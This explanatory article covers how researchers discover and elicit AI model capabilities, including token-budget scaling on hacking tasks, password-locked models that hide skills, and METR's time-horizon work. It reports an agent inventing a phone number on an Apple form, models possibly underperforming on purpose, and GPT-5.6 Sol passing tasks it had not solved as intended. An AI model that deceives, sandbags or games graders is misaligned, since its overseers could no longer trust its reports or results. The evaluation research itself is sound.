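# How researchers discover what newly released AI models can do

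## What it means to discover a capability

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities from training rather than from rules that programmers write. In the first stage of training, the developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text. In later stages, the developer rewards answers that people or automatic checks judge to be good. Developers target some skills, especially coding, but most of what a trained model can do results from these broad objectives without anyone having asked for it. No list of its skills exists, so people have to discover them by trying things and seeing what works.

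Testers also cannot safely infer one skill from another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, described the abilities of current models as "jagged". Leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggle to count the objects in an image. The search for a model's capabilities therefore begins before its release and continues for years afterwards, among people with very different resources.

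### Capabilities, tendencies and setups

A capability is something a model can do under at least one workable setup, whether or not the model does it by default. The setup is everything around the model during the attempt, including the prompt (the text the user gives it), the tools and the number of tries. Elicitation means getting a trained model to show its best performance through tools, better prompts, larger budgets or further training.

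Two parts of the setup, the scaffold and the token budget, matter especially for recent models. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In each pass through the loop, the model proposes a step, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, measured in tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one.

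The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the same model can do with better elicitation. A capability overhang is the set of abilities that a released model already has but that nobody has yet found or used. Testers can measure an elicitation gap once they have the better setup, but they can only guess at an overhang. Further training makes both ideas a little less clear, because a short round may bring out a skill the model already had, while a long one may teach it a new skill, and researchers have not agreed on where to draw the line.

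What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the two with different formulas. For a capability, it uses a standard formula from test theory, P = σ(a(θ − b)), where P is the chance of success on a task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply success rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers P. For a propensity, it multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only when the model has neither too much nor too little of the tendency.

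Their example is a model with a bias towards red objects that must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias can cause the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias can. The model can compare the numbers in both cases, so any error comes from its bias.

In practice, refusals are the most common test result that shows a model's tendencies but not its abilities. Developers train models to decline certain requests, so a tester who asks for a working cyberattack and is refused hasn't learned whether the model could produce one. Conversely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a completed task shows little about when a system would attempt it or how reliably it would succeed. The paper credits Shevlane and colleagues (2023) with separating the two kinds of test for dangerous abilities.

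### One success and many failures

One genuine success settles that a capability exists. Failures never settle that it does not, because every failure belongs to a particular setup.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an AI agent (a model in a scaffold that lets it act on its own) to build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review. In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The researchers had to step in five times, but four of these interventions had nothing to do with the agent's ability, because either Apple's rules required a human or the scaffold software had crashed. An automatic test might well have scored any of these four as a failure. In the fifth, the agent had lost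 track of login details that the researchers had supplied earlier.

The run shows that an agent could do this in 2026, but not how often, since a single success may come from a setup that usually fails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates at a given cost alongside such demonstrations where that is affordable. The run's logs also contain an example of propensity. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up, although it had asked for help with the login details.

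A success also has to reflect real ability, because test questions leak into training data and a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Testers can miss a real ability by chance. Suppose that a model solves a task on 2% of tries and that the tries are independent. The probability that k tries all fail is 0.98 to the power k, so ten tries miss the ability 82% of the time and a hundred tries miss it 13% of the time. A tester needs 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

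The same reasoning run backwards gives the most that a string of failures can prove. After k straight failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate p is the value at which such a string would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^k = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives k · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/k. A hundred failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with up to about 0.3%. Ten failures are compatible with a rate of up to 26% (the approximation gives 30%), so they rule out very little.

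Even 0.3% is a lot once a model is in wide use, since it would allow up to 3,000 successes in a million attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for harmful outputs, which may be absent from a small trial but appear among billions of requests. The researchers estimated the probability that each query would produce the behaviour, tracked how the largest of these probabilities grew as they added queries, and extended the trend to larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts worked at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested.

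These calculations apply to only one setup. A model that fails a thousand times with one prompt may still succeed with another, and nobody can list every possible prompt, tool and scaffold. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's own evaluation as "a lower bound, not an upper bound", and asks developers to publish the elicitation conditions with the result.

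Some decisions still need an upper bound on what a model can do. A developer that wants to release a model because it cannot help with a serious cyberattack has to argue that the testers did not under-elicit it, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) makes this an explicit step in such an argument. The claim can be narrowed to what a particular kind of attacker could elicit, and the template asks for more thorough elicitation when the feared attacker is more sophisticated. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI governance, reports that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time, because they found the absolute limit too hard to determine.

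Testing does not always settle what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues recount that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. That finding is weaker than evidence that the models would give such help.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues) showed that large models did far better at arithmetic if they wrote out their working, which made plain how much can depend on the setup. The researchers worked mainly with GSM8K, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of maths word problems. The usual method at the time was to put a few example questions with their answers in the prompt, followed by the new question. Wei and colleagues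 kept this method and did not change the models, but they rewrote the answers in eight examples to show the intermediate steps.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and fed its text back with a request for the final answer.

| Model | Test | Direct answer, % correct | With steps, % correct | Source |
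|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B (Google) | GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 | Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-3 175B (OpenAI) | GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 | Wei and colleagues |
| Codex (OpenAI) | GSM8K | 19.7 | 63.1 | Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-3, no examples | GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | Kojima and colleagues |
| GPT-3, no examples | MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | Kojima and colleagues |

GPT-3 and Codex were already available to OpenAI's customers, so anyone with an account could have found this. Reynolds and McDonell came close in 2021, when they suggested the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" but didn't measure its effect across a range of tasks. Kojima and colleagues later tested that sentence on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, and it scored 72.2%. They also remark that researchers took worked examples for granted on such problems, so much so that the original chain-of-thought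 paper gave no scores for prompts without them.

Several checks by Wei and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning itself caused the improvement. They had models print a row of dots as long as the equation to test whether extra computation alone would help, and it did not. Asking for the reasoning after the answer did not help either. The benefit depended heavily on model size. For most models under 10 billion parameters, writing out steps lowered scores, so a researcher who extrapolated from experiments on small models would have concluded that the idea was a bad one.

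The exact words mattered too. Kojima and colleagues tried adding sixteen different sentences on MultiArith, and accuracy ranged from 9.3% to 78.7%. "Let's think" reached 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" scored slightly lower than adding no sentence. The trick brought no gain on two sets of common-sense questions. On one of these, StrategyQA, GPT-3 scored either 12.7% or 54.3% without any reasoning, depending only on the phrase that asked for the final answer. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half right. The lower score almost certainly reflects answers in the wrong format, but a tester who had tried only that phrase would have reported it as the model's ability.

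Developers have since trained models to reason in steps without a prompt that tells them to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the original method required users to write a new prompt for each kind of task, and that developers now fine-tune models (train them further, on narrower data) to reason this way and can pass the skill on to much smaller models. The large change came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o-series. According to Goemans and colleagues, giving earlier models more room to write had not been very effective, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made the extra text useful.

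This history supports two readings. One is that the models of 2022 already had an ability that nobody was using until better prompts uncovered it, which fits the table, since the parameters stayed the same. The other is that much of what today's models do with long reasoning is new and came from later training. Both are probably partly right, and we can't tell them apart from scores alone.

### Capability overhang after GPT-4

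In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, applied the idea of an overhang to the model. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its deployment partners had "a clue" about the true extent of what GPT-4 could do, and that people would discover it together over the coming years (quoted in Willison, 2023). The range of possible misuse was therefore also unknown.

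Clark was still making the point in December 2025. His newsletter issue *Import AI 438* described a test in which ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers had built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising program assigns work to as many sub-agents as it needs and a separate module sorts the findings. With ARTEMIS, AI models performed at the level of the professionals. Three existing scaffolds found nothing, two because the agent refused the task and one because it got stuck in a rigid plan. Clark concluded that today's systems are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear". The three failures support this for hacking, and two of them came from a tendency to refuse.

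The overhang seems smaller than it was in 2023, at least for ordinary tasks, because training now does much of what clever prompts used to do. Goemans and colleagues also observe that most products built on a model do not meaningfully extend what it can do, and that simple additions help less as models improve. Elaborate systems with many agents and tools, however, can gain more from a strong model than from a weak one. Goemans and colleagues add that no developer can test for overhang that comes from assets only others hold, such as classified data or specialised hardware. They want researchers to forecast overhangs, but concede that the effect of new scaffolds is harder to extrapolate than that of a larger token budget.

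### The searchers and their access

The developer is the first to search for a model's capabilities and has the most freedom to do so. It can test unfinished versions and versions without safety training, look at the model's internal activity and train the model further. Everyone else has only the access the developer allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three types of access. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of internal signals and the chance to fine-tune the model. White-box access gives the tester full access to the internals.

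Government institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Independent non-profit evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have also done so in pilot projects with developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites these as examples of deeper access, but notes that outside testers often get only black-box access and that developers decide whether they get any access at all. Early-access customers are companies that receive a model before its general release and try it on their own work, which may not resemble a test.

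Most academics and the public get the model on release day or later. Safeguards on the commercial version can hide what the underlying model is able to do, and usage limits can prevent testers from making enough attempts. A tester limited to twenty attempts will miss an ability that appears in 2% of attempts about two times out of three. The public makes up for usage limits by having many users, but most of them keep no record of what they tried, so others can't learn from their failures.

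Whether several searchers do better than one depends on how differently they search. Wei and colleagues report trying to write a prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors tried their best and failed, but a third wrote a prompt that solved the task perfectly. Running the first two authors' prompts another thousand times would not have made up for the lack of the third author's prompt.

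If five teams each have an independent 30% chance of finding some ability, all five will miss it 17% of the time. If all five run the same prompts on the same benchmark, they will miss it 70% of the time, the same as a single team. Real teams fall somewhere between. Correlated search, in which teams tend to find and miss the same things, reduces coverage, the share of what there is to find that the group has found. In the ARTEMIS test, the participants found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, but none found more than 13, so the best participant alone would have left almost three quarters undiscovered. Outsiders may be useful for the same reason. Kapoor and colleagues argue that independent evaluators often find what a developer's own testers miss while concentrating on threats they already know.

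Repeating a test is useful because, when many people try many setups and report the best result, part of that result is luck. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect in a related case, choosing the best of 21 models for each question across 16 benchmarks. Without a correction for luck, ten runs per question overstated accuracy by up to 8.7%, and the error grows with the number of models compared and shrinks with the number of runs. After the correction, a perfect choice of model would cut errors by 54% on average compared with each benchmark's top model. Choosing the best of many prompts or scaffolds inflates results in the same way. A second team that reruns the winning setup on fresh attempts adds nothing to coverage, but it gets a success rate that the first team's selection has not inflated.

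## Eliciting an ability: larger token budgets and deliberately hidden skills

Testers who think a score understates a model's ability can try to raise it in several ways without building a new model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which describes practice at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists five: better prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise or debate one another. Fine-tuning is a sixth. AISI cites research estimating that the gains from such techniques match those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

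### Six methods in order of cost

Writing a new prompt costs almost nothing and changes only the text that the model reads. A new prompt was enough to produce the chain-of-thought results of 2022. Prompts for today's agents deal more with managing long tasks. They can include instructions to keep a to-do list or split the work into parts, along with a count of the tokens remaining.

Without tools such as a command line, a model can write a program but can't run it, so it never sees the error messages it could use to correct the program. In its guidelines, METR (2024) asked testers to provide at least a command line, room to reason in steps, and a way to continue when a task outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. METR had not yet run a full evaluation using these guidelines and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

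Running the model several times and keeping the best answer multiplies the cost by the number of attempts. It helps only if the answers vary and there is some way to recognise the best one. A METR survey of ways to measure ability (2026) quotes Brown and colleagues (2024), who raised the number of attempts across four orders of magnitude and found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing. When no program could check the answers and a majority vote or scoring model chose one instead, accuracy stopped improving after several hundred attempts. According to the same survey, AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved close to 0% of problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

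A scaffold takes engineering time as well as tokens, but it lets the model act on the results of its earlier steps, which separate attempts do not. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared four methods on 15 hard coding tasks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, giving each the same number of tokens.

| Tokens per task | Reasoning only | Best of several attempts | One agent in a loop | Proposer and reviewer |
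|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% | 91.1% |

At 1,000 tokens, picking the best of several attempts was clearly the strongest method. At 5,000 it was well behind the two methods that use feedback, both of which solved at least 97.8% of the tasks at 20,000. A tester who compared methods only at the smallest budget would have picked the wrong one for any larger budget. The sample is so small that each task changes a score by almost 7 points, but the gaps at 5,000 tokens are about twice that.

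More elaborate scaffolds don't always do better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models, with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. The simplest of these, ReAct, has the model take an action, shows it the result and repeats. When METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, or about half, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% with OpenAI's GPT-5. The likely reason is that the commercial scaffolds expect a human user who checks in from time to time. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, although there was no user.

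Multi-agent setups use tokens on several model instances at every step. In Triframe, the METR scaffold in the GPT-5 comparison, one instance advises on strategy, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals before the software carries out the highest-rated one. Whether this is worth the extra tokens depends on the model. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that GPT-5 does better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 with ReAct. In *Interaction Scaling*, the proposer and reviewer solved about as many tasks as the single agent and differed mainly in reliability and token use.

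Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, which requires training data, expertise and a kind of access that developers often withhold from outsiders. It also has a limit that simpler methods lack. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that training on human demonstrations can't bring out an ability the demonstrators don't have, and may lower a model's score, because the best strategy for a model can differ from the best one for a person. In one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model that learned to copy the humans would check its score less often.

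Redwood Research also suggests that testers standing in for human attackers can judge whether they have done enough by comparing their own labour and skill with the attackers'. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, probably outnumber the lone terrorists they represent and have more skill. But no team of contractors can stand in for all the researchers who will keep improving scaffolds after a model's release, so testers have to repeat their work as methods advance. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would solve more tasks, or how much each further unit of effort would yield.

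### Fifty million tokens on cyber tasks

The token budget is the easiest part of the setup to vary, because raising it takes money but hardly any skill. Evaluators usually cap it to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 the cap seemed harmless, because many agents soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, and longer runs usually cost more without improving the results much.

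In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed, at least for hacking. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risks, each ran models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private collection of tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one pass through the agent's loop. Recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Runs of this length don't fit in a model's context window, so both organisations compacted the history as it grew to help the agent keep track of earlier work.

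Larger token budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million, already a generous limit, would have recorded that the models could not solve these tasks.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If S is the success rate and T the number of tokens, this means that

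S(T) ≈ S(T₀) + b · log₂(T/T₀)

where T₀ is any starting budget and b is the gain per doubling. AISI illustrates the stakes with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget has grown 25-fold, which is log₂ 25, or about 4.6 doublings. The 25-point gain therefore comes to about 5.4 points per doubling.

Each further gain of 5.4 points takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. Going from 2 to 4 million tokens takes 2 million more, and going from 25 to 50 million takes 25 million more. The line can't continue forever in either direction, because in this example it would reach zero at about 1 million tokens and 100% after 13 more doublings, at roughly 400 billion tokens per attempt. It describes the middle of the range, and a forecaster who extends it far beyond the tested budgets needs some other reason to think it holds.

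Single runs were still fairly cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averaged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Repetition makes testing expensive. At AISI's average, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 per model, and a tester comparing several scaffolds would pay that for each one.

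### Cost per success

Researchers with a larger budget must also decide when to stop. Irregular looks at the expected cost per success, which its *When Success Rates Mislead* defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, an actor who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is c/p. On one challenge involving the misuse of a cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each. Although the success rate was low, the expected cost per success was $3.81 divided by 0.017, or about $224, which many criminals could afford.

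The article's other example shows how much the stopping point matters. In a challenge that combined a known vulnerability with movement through a network, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs. The average run cost $40.18, so each success cost about $965, counting the failed runs. Successful runs cost only $7.15 on average, because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, while most failures use up the whole allowance. A tighter limit would probably have saved a lot of money on failed runs.

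A token limit that is too low ends runs before any of them can succeed. As the limit rises, the cost per success should fall, reach a low point and then rise again. AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their difficult challenges. They suggest that evaluators use the low point to avoid overstating what a success would cost an attacker. The low point is less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, because models solve some of the hardest tasks only in runs that go far beyond it.

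For tasks that a model never solves, Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. After k straight failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/k. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost per success is therefore at least about c·k/3, or a third of the money spent. For a task still unsolved after $10,000, that means more than about $3,300 per success in that setup, with 95% confidence. Giving up after $2 gives a bound of only 67 cents, which is too low to be useful.

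The measure suits attackers who can try many targets and lose nothing by failing. It works poorly for a state-backed group targeting one well-defended system, because a single failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the way in. Prices also fall, so Irregular recommends reporting token counts alongside dollars.

### Where a larger budget helps

AISI noted several limits to its study. All of the tasks were in cybersecurity. The researchers could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, although older models gained less in the same kind of scaffold. The samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the rates precisely. METR's survey describes a further problem that can affect any curve of success against budget. Evaluators often get the score at a small budget by checking how far a long run had come by that point. This matches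 a real short run only if the agent would have worked the same way under the shorter limit, and a person who expects to work for a day plans differently from one who has a week.

AISI also noted that METR's results suggest the scaling may not hold for all software engineering tasks. In METR's scaffold comparison, the performance of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed.

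McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the question more widely for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with five attempts per task and up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other only that the software had saved it. The table gives averages across models. Its last two columns compare one long attempt with ten attempts that together have the same token budget.

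| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain over usual budget, points | One long attempt, % solved | Ten shorter attempts, % solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
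| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1 | 78.4 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied so much between models that the standard deviation was almost as large as the average. The FrontierMath sample also had only twelve problems. HealthBench gives partial credit, so in the last two columns "solved" means scoring above the median.

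On this evidence, larger budgets barely improve performance on software tasks. But AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post about the same research, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, and that TerminalBench scores were still rising at ten times the usual budget. Both can be right because the gains are measured from different starting budgets. McFadyen and colleagues started from the top of the range that published evaluations use, which is 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench. The post's "ten times the usual budget" makes sense only if the usual budget is at the bottom of that range. METR's quadrupling began at 8 million tokens, so it may also have missed most of the rise.

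The best explanation so far for the differences between fields is that extra tokens help when the agent can check its own work. An agent can run its code or try its exploit and see whether it worked. A medical answer gives no such signal, and on HealthBench every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation: repeated attempts raised the score by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Few users have someone on hand who can check answers to expert questions, so the larger gain is better evidence of what the models could do with a reliable checker than of what they do in ordinary use.

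The evidence from hacking tasks is mixed. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, rose unevenly with spending. On BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security work, extra budget and tool calls brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than weaker runs. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) is harder to reconcile with AISI's result because its negative finding is also on Cybench. A substantially larger budget barely improved one model's performance, even though the model regularly hit its token limit. The researchers call it only Model E, so readers can't tell whether it belongs to the older generation that gained less in AISI's tests.

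Newer models appear to use long runs better. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its five attempts succeeded, which rules out most lucky one-offs. Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks analysed this way, including AISI's cyber tasks, and solved those tasks more consistently on five of the six. Reductions in token use were less regular. A fixed small budget therefore hides more of what a new model can do than of what an old one could. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the strongest recent models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours, and that with 50 million tokens, this rises to about 14 hours. Progress over the past year appears about 60% faster at the larger budget.

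The time a task takes a skilled person also helps predict the token budget an agent needs. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded. This number grew roughly in line with the human time. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens and hour-long tasks took millions, while week-long work runs into billions. A single cap for all tasks therefore cuts off the longest ones first. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached 30 million tokens.

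### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with 50 million tokens can use them on one attempt or on 25 attempts of 2 million each. If a model has a 5% chance of solving any given task at the smaller budget, the probability that at least one of the 25 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, compared with 30% for a single long run in AISI's example. But if the 5% is an average over tasks, and the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, 25 attempts still solve only 5% of tasks. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so evaluators need several attempts at each task to distinguish them.

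The benchmarks lie between these extremes, as the last two columns of the table show. Ten shorter attempts did much better than one long one on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where a question needs little preparatory work. On the other three benchmarks, ten attempts did only slightly better, and only when the total budget was close to the largest McFadyen and colleagues tried, because with smaller budgets each attempt ended too soon. The newest models gained least from starting over. On FrontierMath, three of them solved fewer problems with ten attempts than with one.

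*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) turns this trade-off into a rule for when to restart. The researchers ran four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated the solutions with the Elo system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The best of ten independent attempts has the same odds of beating an eleventh, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. Every tenfold increase in independent attempts is therefore worth exactly 400 points, and a single long session is better only as long as it gains more than that per tenfold increase in tokens. Every system kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but the rate of improvement fell as the budget grew, and past a certain point fresh sessions gained more.

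Several attempts raise the score further if they come from different models. Fowler and colleagues got a 54% cut in errors by choosing the best model for each question, and calculated that also keeping the best of several runs would cut errors by 82%. They also estimated that the right choice of model for each question would match the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. The 82% figure assumes a judge that costs nothing and never makes a mistake. Such a judge nearly exists for code with a complete set of tests. On multiple-choice questions, however, keeping the best of several runs rewards guessing, because ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time. One of their 16 benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, uses four-option questions. Most of the researchers also work at Martian, a company that sells software for choosing between models. The 82% figure is best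 read as an upper limit on what single-run scores leave out, and as a realistic estimate only where checking an answer is cheap.

### Skills hidden behind a password

When a model's score stops rising with a larger token budget, either the model or the method used to elicit the ability may have reached its limit. Researchers can tell which by deliberately hiding a skill in a model and then testing which methods recover it.

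*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. A tester without the password tries to match the score the model gets with it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the whole skill, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow field. The model couldn't have learned the rest of the skill from those demonstrations, so the training must have uncovered it rather than taught it. When there were no demonstrations but the researchers could judge answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

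*The Elicitation Game*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared more methods and used a lock designed to resist elicitation better than an ordinary password lock. The researchers built it by adapting circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal activity behind an unwanted answer. They then tried to bring out the hidden skill with fine-tuning, prompting and activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. The prompting methods were worked examples and prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer.

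On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, prompting restored the hidden skill in both kinds of locked model, but steering did not. On programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the skill that circuit-breaking had hidden. Combining methods generally worked better than using one alone. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access for it. An honest and competent tester with only black-box access would have concluded from the programming problems that the model couldn't program. Multiple-choice questions would not have revealed this problem, because they require only a few correct letters, while a working program requires a long series of correct steps.

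It is uncertain how well these results apply to ordinary models. The 2024 researchers warn that their locks differ from the elicitation failures that might occur naturally. A planted lock covers a complete skill with a single obstacle, so removing the obstacle restores the whole skill at once. An untapped ability in a new model may need a better scaffold, a larger budget and an idea that nobody has had, and if people can't do the task either, there may be no demonstrations to train on. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well fine-tuning works. The circuit-broken models have the opposite bias, because the researchers built them to resist the usual methods. A model might also underperform on purpose in a test, and researchers can use locked models to find out in advance which methods would still work if it did.

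The experiments are more useful for testing how well researchers can elicit skills. If a team can't recover a skill it knows is there, it has no grounds for reporting that a model lacks a skill.

### The AI Security Institute's checklist

Much of this work fails, and most failed attempts are never reported outside the team that made them. AISI responded in 2025 with a checklist for elicitation experiments, which its Science of Evaluations team developed over two months for use across the institute. For experimental design, researchers should set a proper baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a small pilot study, and make sure that test questions have not leaked into the data they use to tune the method. The checklist also covers craft, including designing prompts and scaffolds, using tools correctly, and finding and fixing gross failures before drawing conclusions from a score. AISI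 treats the more intuitive parts as norms that will change as its researchers learn more, and a working group keeps them up to date.

The checklist also asks researchers to report both positive and negative results in a common format to prevent duplicated effort. Testing a prompt or scaffold takes as much work when it fails as when it succeeds, and without a record the next colleague will repeat the test.

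Sharing failures carries a risk, because a false negative can stop others from trying something that works. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR found the error by reading the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds, and it rescored those runs. If METR had shared only the scores, other teams might have dropped a scaffold because of a scoring error. A negative result is safe to rely on when it comes with the prompt, the budget and the transcripts, because another team can then check whether the method or the test failed.

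AISI's rule applies only inside the institute. Another organisation could spend a month on a scaffold and would usually have no way to know that AISI had already found it useless. AISI wants common tools and norms across the field, and places where organisations can exchange results responsibly. Responsible exchange is hard for the most dangerous abilities, because a record of which methods bring them out would be as useful to an attacker as to a tester.

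## METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the scoring code at first rejected correct answers. METR had the opposite problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a new model from OpenAI. Sol so often got passing scores on tasks it had not solved in the intended way that METR published three very different estimates of its time horizon and endorsed none of them. Time horizons are the measure METR is best known for. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

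### From many tasks to one number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure for METR because benchmark scores are hard to relate to real work. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR used a later version of the test for Sol. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes this version, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

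To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average. The geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours, for example, is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. Because the professionals start without background knowledge of the project, a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less.

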